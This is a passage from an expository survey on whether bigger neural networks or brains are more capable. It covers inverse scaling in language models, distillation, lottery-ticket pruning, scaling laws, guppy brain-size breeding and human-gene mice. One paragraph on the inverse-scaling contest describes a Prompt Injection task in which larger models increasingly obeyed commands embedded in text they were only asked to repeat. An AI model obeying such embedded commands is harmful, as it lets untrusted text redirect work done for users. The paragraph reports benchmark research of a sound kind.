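They counted regions of the input space in which the same units are active, so that the output changes along a straight line or flat surface. A network with $N$ units and $n$ inputs can have a number of regions that grows exponentially with its depth. At ordinary random strengths, however, Hanin and Rolnick expect an average of only about

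$$\frac{N^n}{n!}$$

regions when $N$ is much larger than $n$. Depth does not appear in this formula. For 20 units and one input it gives about 20 pieces, not 1,024.

A unit creates a boundary between regions wherever it switches on or off. It creates many boundaries only if its total input crosses the switching point many times. This takes either very steep slopes or connection strengths carefully coordinated across layers, and random strengths rarely provide either.

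Hanin and Rolnick tested whether training would produce the coordination on a task where it helps. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in a plane, a task for which more regions are useful. The formula predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, and the networks started with about that many. The number rose during training, but only by a small factor. When there were too many labels to memorise, training failed. Networks that had to memorise wrong labels for handwritten digits also gained only a few regions.

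The theorem behind the formula assumes that the slopes within the network stay moderate. Hanin and Rolnick did not prove that they stay moderate during training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments, mostly on small ones. The number of regions also doesn't measure a network's ability, because a task may need only a few regions in the right places. The results show that starting strengths and training leave most of the extra pieces that depth could provide unused, even when more pieces would help, but they do not show that deeper networks are worse.

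### Language models whose scores fall with size

In the experiments on images and multiplication, the networks scored poorly on the objective they were trained on. By contrast, as language models get larger, they get better at predicting text, which is their training objective, but worse at some other tasks. Researchers call this inverse scaling.

For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar ending, "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger if its training used more computation, whether from more parameters or more data, so their results do not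 isolate the effect of the number of connections.

They suggest four causes:

- The model repeats memorised text instead of following the instructions, as in Memo Trap.
- The model imitates mistakes that people make in the training text.
- The model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- The model picks up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the question.

The first two come from the training objective and the data, since a model that predicts human writing well also predicts its clichés and errors. The last two depend more on how the question is posed, although training on text prediction doesn't particularly favor the intended task.

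A smaller model can outscore a larger one without having an ability that the larger one lacks. In one of the prize-winning tasks, the model has to pick what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model that guesses at random gets half of such questions right, while a larger one that has learned what beagles are but misses the "not" can get nearly all of them wrong. In another task, Modus Tollens, the model has to judge whether an argument is valid, and the right answer is always "yes". Small models scored close to 100%, but a model that always answers "yes" would do so without using any logic. These tasks refute the claim that a larger model solves every problem a smaller one solves, but they are weaker evidence that the smaller model is more capable.

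If larger models score worse because they do an easier task instead of the real one, their scores should recover once they become good enough to do the real one. Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks and rose throughout on one, so only four still showed inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues later added results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The table covers the six tasks for which they report both PaLM and GPT-4 results.

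| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Rose throughout | Nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then rose strongly | Good |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | Fell, then rose, but ended below the smallest model | Nearly perfect |
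| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | Fell, then rose slightly | Worse than chance |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the information that is new | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Fell | Mixed |

McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as earlier models, so changes other than size may explain some of its results. They also objected to calling Memo Trap and two other tasks recovered, because the largest PaLM model still did worse on them than small models did.

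Changing the question also helped. When Jason Wei and colleagues put one worked example before it, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, PaLM models of every size solved Modus Tollens almost perfectly. The larger models could evidently do this task with the connections they already had, but the original question did not get them to do it.

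One task, Prompt Injection, showed the opposite trend. The model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any commands in it. As models got larger, they first improved as they learned to follow the pattern of the examples, then got worse as they began to follow the commands. The improvement among smaller models therefore did not predict how larger ones would perform.

Recent work still treats inverse scaling as an exception. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on most tasks improves with scale and uses the contest's tasks as its examples of the opposite. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from model size to reasoning time, using tasks designed so that models do worse when they reason longer. This matters for the simulation argument because a system that could stop early may still keep reasoning and spoil a good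 answer.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models do worse, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 70 to 405 billion parameters scored 41–54%, while those with 2 to 13 billion scored 48–68%. This gap is a poor measure of the models' general ability, because the comparison covers only problems on which larger models do worse. But the pattern appeared in four separate families of models, so a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain it. According to the paper's title, limiting the length of answers also reverses the ranking. If so, the larger models can solve many of these problems, and they do worse because of how they answer when length is not limited.

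## Experiments on what small networks can hold but not learn

Small networks can also fail to learn functions they can represent, and a larger network can sometimes help them, usually through distillation. Researchers train a large network (the teacher) on the original data, then train a small one (the student) to copy the teacher's outputs. If the student becomes more accurate than an identical network trained on the original answers, the small network could represent the better function, but ordinary training failed to find it.

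### Shallow networks that copy deep ones

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units to copy deeper networks that identified the speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard collection of recordings. The teacher, the model being copied, averaged the outputs of nine deep networks. Ba and Caruana had no additional recordings, so they reused the 1.1 million training examples without the labels and trained the shallow networks to match the teacher's scores.

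| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep, three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | Teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Teacher (nine deep networks) | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

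Making the shallow network 50 times as wide did not help when it learned from the labels. When trained on the teacher's scores instead, the smaller shallow network performed as well as the deep network of the same size. This student network also had a narrow extra layer that only adds up weighted inputs. The layer speeds up training but can only reduce what a network can represent. The shallow network trained on labels could therefore represent everything the student learned, but it did not learn this from the labels.

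The student benefited from more informative targets rather than new recordings, since the teacher had learned from the same collection. The label for a picture of a truck is just "truck", while a teacher's scores might also show that the picture looks a little like a car and nothing like a frog. Ba and Caruana say a teacher can also reduce the effect of mistakes in the labels. They found that shallow networks trained on labels started to overfit before they had learned an accurate function, and they suggest that better training methods might let these networks do as well without a teacher. This failure is therefore milder than the one with parity, where gradient descent has almost no signal to follow.

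They also ran the experiment on the CIFAR-10 pictures. A shallow network's error was 21.8% when it trained on labels and 14.2% when it trained on a teacher's scores. But the network with a teacher also trained on a million extra pictures that the teacher had scored, so the teacher's scores may not explain the whole improvement.

Experiments on pictures also revealed a limit to the method, since students with few or no convolutional layers fell well short of their teacher. Convolutional layers look for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) used a much better teacher, a group of 16 deep convolutional networks that classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Students with 31.6 million parameters reached 92.6% with four convolutional layers, 87.7% with one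 and at most 74.3% with none. A student with two convolutional layers and only a million parameters reached 87.9%, slightly more than the student with one convolutional layer and over 30 times as many parameters.

The teacher did help the shallow students. A student with one convolutional layer and 10 million parameters reached 84.6% accuracy when trained on labels and 87.3% when trained to match the teacher. Urban and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings to give the shallow students a fair chance, but they acknowledge that such a failure could still be due to poor training. So we don't know whether the one-layer students could not represent the teacher's function, or could represent it but failed to learn it.

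### Pruning and lottery tickets

Another way to get a small network from a large one is pruning, which deletes connections after training. It often removes 90% of them with little loss of accuracy, so the small network that remains can clearly represent a good solution. But when researchers gave such networks new random strengths and trained them again, they usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the original starting strengths can make the difference. Their procedure was as follows:

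1. Give a large network random connection strengths and record them.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the connections whose trained strengths are closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining connections to their recorded starting strengths and train the smaller network.

They repeated the cycle many times, typically deleting a fifth of the remaining connections in each round, so about 21% were left after seven rounds. In a network with 266,000 connections that recognised handwritten digits, the pruned network at this size learned faster and was more accurate than the full network. With 3.6% of the connections, it still did about as well as the full network. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning to 4.6% of the connections raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

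Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets, because the random draw had given them starting strengths from which they could learn well. To test this, they kept the same connections but drew new starting strengths. At 21% of the original size, the digit network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation error as it had with its original starting strengths, and was half a percentage point less accurate. Both versions fitted the training examples perfectly, so the starting strengths affected how well they handled new examples.

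These subnetworks need training, unlike those in the theorems about random networks. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets. This resembles the explanation about spare components from Alexander's friend.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, that the advantage of the original starting strengths depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They removed 80% of the connections from a network called VGG-16. With a low learning rate, the ticket scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10, while the network with new random strengths scored 92.1%. With the higher, more usual rate, both scored 93.7%.

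Liu and colleagues also showed that the large network is often unnecessary if pruning removes whole units. After they removed units from a 34-layer network for ImageNet, it reached 72.6% accuracy when it kept its trained connection strengths and trained a little longer, and 73.0% when it started again from random strengths with a full training budget. The large network was more useful when they removed individual connections. A 50-layer network that had lost 60% of its connections reached 76.1% with its inherited strengths and 74.9% from a random start.

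Pruning can also show where a network needs its units. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of narrowed VGG network from random connection strengths, one with layer widths chosen by pruning and one with every layer narrowed equally. The pruned design reached the same accuracy with a fifth as many parameters. In more modern networks, the pruned designs were often no better than the uniform ones.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that the original procedure fails in larger networks with standard training settings. A pruned 50-layer network for ImageNet was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full one, about the same as randomly chosen subnetworks. The procedure worked again if they reset the connections to their values from about 5% of the way through training, rather than their initial values. To find out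 why, they trained two copies of each subnetwork on the same examples in different orders. The heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when both copies ended in the same low-error region, which suggests that early training had already determined where they would end up.

The pattern of surviving connections does not transfer well to a network with different starting strengths, partly because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. The third unit in one network may correspond to the seventeenth in another. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained two full networks, matched their units and rearranged the pattern to fit. With 90% of the connections removed, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.7% to 89.4%, compared with 91.2% for the ticket with its own early strengths. The method still needed a short period of full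 training first, since neither kind of subnetwork did well from random strengths.

So a winning ticket contains information that comes from training the large network. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. Their tickets returned to regions that the full network had already found, which implies that nobody could have identified the tickets without first training the full network.

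### Training large, then compressing

A large network can be worth training even if the network people eventually use has to be small. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) studied this under a limit on training time. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and various widths, each for a million seconds (about 11.6 days). They then adapted the models to a language task and compressed them by pruning and by storing each connection strength with fewer bits.

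For most memory limits, the most accurate model was a large, heavily compressed one. Pruning 30–40% of the connections and storing each of the rest in 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well. If a model starts with 32 bits per connection, removing 40% of the connections and storing the others in 8 bits each reduces its memory to 15% of the original, not counting the record of which connections remain.

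Two advantages produced this result. The larger models reached a given error in fewer steps, which usually more than made up for the extra time per step. They also lost less accuracy when compressed, and compression changed their individual connection strengths less, although nobody had trained them for this. Because the larger models had completed fewer training steps, which might have made them easier to compress, Li and colleagues also compressed models from different stages of training and found that the stage made little difference.

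This does not contradict the finding that some pruned networks train just as well from scratch. Liu and colleagues usually gave the small network at least as many passes through the data as the large one, and sometimes as much computation, whereas Li and colleagues studied what people can achieve in a fixed time.

### Learning more from each example

Large language models also need less text to reach a given level of performance. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use

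$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$L$ is the error in predicting text, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). $E$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, and the other letters are positive constants.

Two models have the same error if the sum in brackets is the same, so a larger $N$ can make up for a smaller $D$. Suppose, for illustration, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1/3 and the two terms start out equal. Multiplying the number of parameters by eight halves the first term, so the second can grow by half without changing the error. The larger model then needs about 30% as much text. Even an infinitely large model would need 12.5% as much, because the second term could only double.

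The larger model also needs more computation per token. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so the model in this example needs 2.4 times as much computation in total, despite training on less text. For a fixed amount of computation, there is a best model size, and a common rule of thumb for finding it is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $D = 20N$ gives $120N^2$ operations, so with a hundred times as much computation, the model should be ten times as large and train on ten times as much text. A larger model would use up the computation before it had trained on enough text.

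Developers often make models smaller than the rule suggests and train them on far more text. This makes training less efficient, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, and running a popular model can cost more than training it.

The advantage of size also shrinks when text is scarce. When Li and colleagues used only 5% of their 3.4 billion words, a 24-layer model no longer learned faster than a 12-layer one. With 1%, the largest models did worse because they overfitted. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) attributes overfitting on repeated text partly to the usual training settings. With better-tuned regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its examples too closely, results again improved predictably with scale. Large models may therefore do worse partly because they are trained with settings that suit smaller models or larger collections of text.

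### When a teacher stops helping

The same formula helps show when distillation is worthwhile. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation worked better than direct training when the student had a modest amount of text or computation. With enough of either, direct training always did as well or better, and the amount needed grew with the size of the student.

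For language models, a teacher seems to make learning faster without raising the limit of what a small model can learn. But training the teacher also takes compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher is trained only to teach one student, using all the compute to train the small model directly gives a better model. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

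A better teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teachers improved, their outputs became harder for the students to match, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of the teachers' greater accuracy. The teacher's size affected the student only by changing the teacher's error, so a small teacher with long training could work as well as a larger one with less. Some students outperformed their teachers.

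Even a weak teacher can be useful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved a student's predictions on all 12 collections of text, by 1.5% to 22%. A teacher trained on 10 billion tokens predicted ordinary web text considerably worse than the student, but still slightly improved the student's predictions on nine of the 12.

Distillation can also teach a student model to reason step by step, if it trains on the teacher's written solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of training a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did not enable the model to solve problems beyond those it could already solve given many attempts. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, gave it new patterns of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter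 model could evidently hold these patterns, but did not learn them through trial and error. The comparison covers one distilled model and the reinforcement learning methods of the time.

Even smaller models may not benefit from such solutions. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently gain from long solutions or larger teachers. They learned more from short, simple solutions, and most from a mixture of long and short ones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but notes that earlier studies had not examined how much it matters in realistic use.

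In recent results, whether distillation helps depends heavily on the task. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) found no systematic benefit from distillation on the narrow task of predicting the next step in a process. The smallest models trained directly on the task beat much larger language models adapted to it. Distillation remains common for general language models, and researchers are still improving it. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher and student models altered text early in training and normal text later. This improves the student, although average accuracy on test tasks changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for models with 135 million parameters.

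### Small new models against large old ones

Some recent small models match or beat far larger ones without copying them. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out a rule from a few example grids, and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than most large language models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

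The model makes up for its size by using the same connections repeatedly. It keeps two lists of numbers, $z_L$ and $z_H$, and updates them with one small network $f$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\; z_L),$$

where $x$ is the encoded puzzle. It updates $z_L$ several times, then $z_H$ once, and repeats the whole cycle. With three cycles of six updates to $z_L$, for example, $f$ runs 21 times. The signal then passes through 42 layers, although the model only has to store two. An earlier model of this kind used separate networks for the two lists. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), it had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, so sharing one network made the newer model both smaller and better.

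This is strong evidence that a few million parameters can represent a good method for many of these puzzles. The far larger language models had not learned an equally good method, or at least did not use it. But the small model was trained for puzzles, while the language models also had to write, translate and program, so the result does not show that 7 million parameters are enough for all of that.

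Falling prices suggest a similar trend in general-purpose models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the price per token for a given benchmark score may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate is that the cost falls 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models.

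A model can be cheaper without being smaller, because chips, software and profit margins also affect its price. Even when the newer model is known to be smaller, it usually differs from the older one in its training data, its training method and the number of steps it takes to produce each answer. It may also have learned from a larger model, in which case its success depended partly on someone training that model first.

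Such comparisons are further cases of a smaller network beating a larger one, but they cannot show how the older, larger model would have performed with the newer data and methods. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Busbridge and colleagues are more informative about size, because both groups trained models of different sizes on the same kind of data with similar methods. The larger models generally learned more from the same amount of text, as long as there was enough of it.

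## Experiments that enlarge animal brains

Biologists can also breed or genetically alter animals to have larger brains and test them against members of the same species with smaller ones. These experiments are better evidence of what brain size itself does than comparisons between species, which also differ in their bodies, senses and ways of life.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Much of the evidence comes from guppies, small tropical fish that Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred for larger and smaller brains in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. A fish's brain can only be weighed after its death, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The researchers then weighed the parents' brains and compared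 each with the usual brain weight for a fish of that length. Out of 75 pairs, they used the offspring of the 15 with the largest relative brains to start one line and the offspring of the 15 with the smallest to start another. They did this in three separate populations and repeated the selection in each generation. A difference that appears in all three populations is unlikely to be an accident of a few families.

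After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9%. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports cell counts from the fifth generation, when the large-brained females had brains about 15.4% heavier, with 11.9% more neurons. An average guppy brain has 4.3 million neurons, so the difference was roughly half a million. The neurons were about as densely packed in both groups, and 11 major brain regions kept the same relative volumes. The larger brain was therefore much like a slightly scaled-up version of the smaller one, far short of the doubling that the blog commenter imagined.

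Large-brained females chose correctly more often in the first learning test. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, and always placed food beside the same number of symbols. They then showed the cards without food and recorded which one she swam to first. The four symbols were half the size of the two in training, but all the symbols were the same size in the test, so a fish could not use size to find the correct card.

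The biologists Healy and Rowe objected that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, or might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that every fish ate during training and that a separate test found no significant difference in appetite. Untrained fish from the same lines also showed no significant difference in preference. The preference result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding a significant difference among trained fish and a non-significant one among untrained fish does not establish that the two results differ from each other.

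*A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment in which male guppies learned a route through a maze. The reward was access to a female, because food motivates males poorly. Large-brained males learned the route faster. Marhounová and colleagues list further advantages in telling potential mates apart and avoiding predators. They also note that the large-brained and small-brained lines have equally sharp vision, so better eyesight does not explain the advantages. Temperament is harder to rule out, because the large-brained fish also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, and a calmer fish may do better in a test tank.

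### Tests without an advantage

In some tests, the larger brain made no difference or led to more mistakes. For *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020), Boussard, Buechel and colleagues trained 96 female guppies from the seventh generation to find food under a red or a yellow disc. By the last day, the small-brained fish were right 93% of the time and the large-brained ones 98%, and the analysis found no effect of brain size. The researchers then swapped the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each swap. Both groups got worse at adjusting to the swaps, whereas some species get better with practice.

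Each swap followed a two-day pause, and on the first trial after the swap, no fish could know that the rule had changed. Large-brained females made more errors on this trial in nine of the ten reversals. Boussard and colleagues conclude that these females remembered the old rule better. Better memory thus led to more wrong answers, much as larger language models were more likely to complete a familiar phrase in the Memo Trap task. The large-brained fish also improved more steeply after each swap, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. But the two groups ended at about the same level, so part of the steeper improvement may just reflect a lower starting point.

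Researchers have also bred two lines of guppies for different sizes of telencephalon, the front part of the brain. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* reports that third-generation males with larger telencephalons did better in a test of self-control. Third-generation females did not differ in performance between the lines, but they did not differ in telencephalon size either, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Individual females with relatively larger telencephalons performed better, however. After five generations, the lines differed by about 10% in telencephalon volume. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no effect on how shoals move.

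### What the larger brains cost

The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as the first experiment had already shown. They also grew more slowly when young and had a weaker innate immune response. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) compared the lifespans of fish kept in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators. Large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, and small-brained fish lived 22% longer, for 1,274 days.

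Large-brained female guppies survived better than small-brained ones when exposed to a predator, but large-brained males did not. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies, half of them large-brained, into each of six artificial streams and later added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females and 44% of the small-brained ones were still alive. Among males, the figures were 38% and 40%, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the large-brained males' brighter colours made them easier to spot, which could have cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain. They did not systematically observe the hunting, so they are inferring that large-brained females were better at evading the predator.

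In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies, because species can make different trade-offs to support large brains. She wanted to see similar research on mammals such as mice.

### Human genes in mice and marmosets

Later experiments have used human DNA, rather than breeding, to enlarge the brains of mammals. Most target the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, by making the cells that produce its neurons divide more.

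| Genetic change | Animal | Effect on the brain | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added gene ARHGAP11B | Adult mice | Larger neocortex, more upper-layer neurons | Better at one learning task, normal at two others, less anxious |
| Added gene ARHGAP11B | Marmoset fetuses | Larger neocortex, with folds | Not measured |
| Human version of HARE5 | Mice | Larger neocortex, more excitatory neurons | No learning result reported |
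| Added human gene SERPINA3 | Mice | Larger neocortex, often with folds | Better learning and memory |

Only humans have the gene ARHGAP11B. Lei Xing and colleagues added it to mice and found that it enlarged the neocortex and that the enlargement lasted into adulthood. *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, from Xing's Max Planck institute, MPI-CBG, describes the test with the most favourable result. The mice lived in a cage with water bottles in the corners, but could drink from only one corner, which changed every day. Those with the added gene made fewer mistakes in finding the right corner.

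The institute's headline overstates the full results. According to the Mouse Genome Informatics database, the same mice performed normally in the Barnes maze, a test of spatial memory, and in a test of whether they associated a place with danger. The added neurons seem to have grown normally, since neuron branching and the number of spines, where many synapses form, did not change. The wiring was therefore at least good enough to preserve ordinary abilities, though these measurements do not show which neurons connect to which.

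*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that in marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene also produced folds at a stage when the neocortex is normally smooth. The researchers studied only fetuses, so the experiment provides no evidence about ability. Wieland Huttner, who led the experiment, said in Technology Networks' *Human specific gene causes a larger neocortex in monkeys* that they considered this ethically necessary because nobody could foresee how the gene would affect brain function after birth. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports more upper-layer neurons in ferrets, which is also a result about anatomy.

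HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is, and one of about 2,700 sequences that stayed nearly the same across mammals but changed markedly in humans. In a first study by Boyd and colleagues (2015), discussed in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, mice with the human version developed a larger cortex. In the follow-up, *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) edited the human version into the mouse genome, which enlarged the neocortex and made activity in different cortical regions more independent. This might help a brain do several things at once, but measuring activity cannot show that the mice could do anything new.

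The SERPINA3 mice are better evidence that enlarging a brain helps. In *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found visible folds in about half of the newborns and better learning and memory in adults. But a gene that affects growth may also change a brain in other ways. None of these experiments added neurons without changing anything else, so we cannot attribute the improvements to size alone.

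### Overgrowth without added ability

Mutations in the human gene PTEN can enlarge the brain without making it more capable. PTEN normally restrains cell growth. When it stops working in the nervous system, neurons grow too many branches and form more synapses, according to *Autistic phenotypes and genetic testing*. *PTEN Hamartoma Tumor Syndrome*, a clinical overview, reports unusually large heads in 80–100% of the people with PTEN mutations whose heads doctors had measured. About 12–20% had intellectual disability or developmental delay, compared with about 3% of the general population. Most people with these mutations have normal intelligence.

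With PTEN mutations, head size overstates the growth of useful tissue. *PTEN Gene and Autism* attributes the larger heads to growth of the cerebellum, the white matter (mostly long connections) and the fluid-filled ventricles. The review also describes increased excitatory connections, which can upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. The mutations are therefore a clear case in which more tissue and more synapses do not bring more ability. They do not show what the same amount of growth would do in a brain with normal PTEN, because the gene also affects how neurons survive and how synapses change.

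### What a genome can specify

The guppies and the ARHGAP11B mice had working brains because their extra neurons followed existing rules of growth. A genome has to rely on such rules because it is far too small to list every connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion connections would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of connections, the list more than doubles, but the genome does not have to grow.

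In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that genomes still encode most animal behaviour, in compressed form, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured connections. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea without learning to. A rule such as "neurons of type A connect to nearby neurons of type B" takes up little space in a genome but can produce millions of connections.

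Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. The small network receives the labels of two units in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them:

$$w_{ij} = g(\text{label}_i,\ \text{label}_j).$$

Two layers of 1,000 units, for example, can have a million connections between them. Ten binary digits are enough to label each unit within its layer, so $g$ needs 20 inputs to identify the two units in a connection. With 20 hidden units and one output, $g$ has 441 adjustable numbers, while the connections whose strengths it generates are over 2,000 times as numerous. It cannot generate every possible set of strengths, so training has to find a $g$ whose output works well.

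Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between two kinds of training, one representing learning within a lifetime and the other evolution across generations. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude into small "genomes". Before any further training, the large networks generated from these genomes could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck helps by favouring simple patterns of connections that a brain can reuse and adapt. Their experiment shows that good wiring can be compressible, but does not show that all useful wiring is. A genome of 6 billion bits has at most $2^{6\text{ billion}}$ versions, far fewer than the possible wirings of a large brain. This limit applies to the connections an animal is born with, since learning can add information that the genome lacks.

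This limit does not prevent a larger brain from containing a smaller one. The smaller brain also grew from a genome, so a genome is enough to specify its inborn wiring. A slightly longer genome might be enough to grow the same brain with some idle neurons beside it. However, the genome could not pass on the connections that a particular small brain acquired by learning. The known mutations also do not just add idle neurons beside an ordinary brain. In the ARHGAP11B mice, the extra neurons thickened the upper layers of the neocortex.

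### Steps that have to survive

Evolution may fail to produce a wiring that would fit into a genome, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Suppose one mutation adds neurons and another gives them useful connections. For every 100 offspring an ordinary animal has, an animal with only the first mutation has 95, because the extra neurons use energy without helping. An animal with only the second has 97, because the new connections disrupt existing circuits. An animal with both has 110. If 1% of a population has only the first mutation, its share falls to about 0.4% after 20 generations. Both mutations may still occur in the same animal by chance, especially in a large population, but selection works against each of them until they do. The population is stuck in much the same way as gradient descent at a bad minimum.

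Brain size was easy to change in guppies. Inherited differences account for about 63% of the variation, and two generations of selection were enough to separate the large- and small-brained lines. But the breeders chose parents by brain size alone, so smaller broods and shorter lives could not stop the trend. In the wild, a larger brain's benefits have to outweigh these disadvantages in each generation, perhaps by helping females escape predators, and those benefits have to come from whatever connections the brain has at the time.

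The size of the genome and the need for surviving ancestors limit which brains can evolve, but not what a set of neurons could compute. A surgeon who could set every synapse by hand would face neither limit. So if no animal with a brain of a certain size has a certain ability, the reason may be that the necessary wiring never evolved, even though the neurons could support it.

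## Brain size, wiring and ability across species

Breeding and gene editing have changed brain size only modestly. Species differ far more, and an elephant has about 300,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee. Evolution and learning have already set the connections in these brains, so comparing species gives evidence about the actuality claim. The comparison is hard to interpret because an elephant also differs from a bee in nearly every other way.

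### Counting neurons

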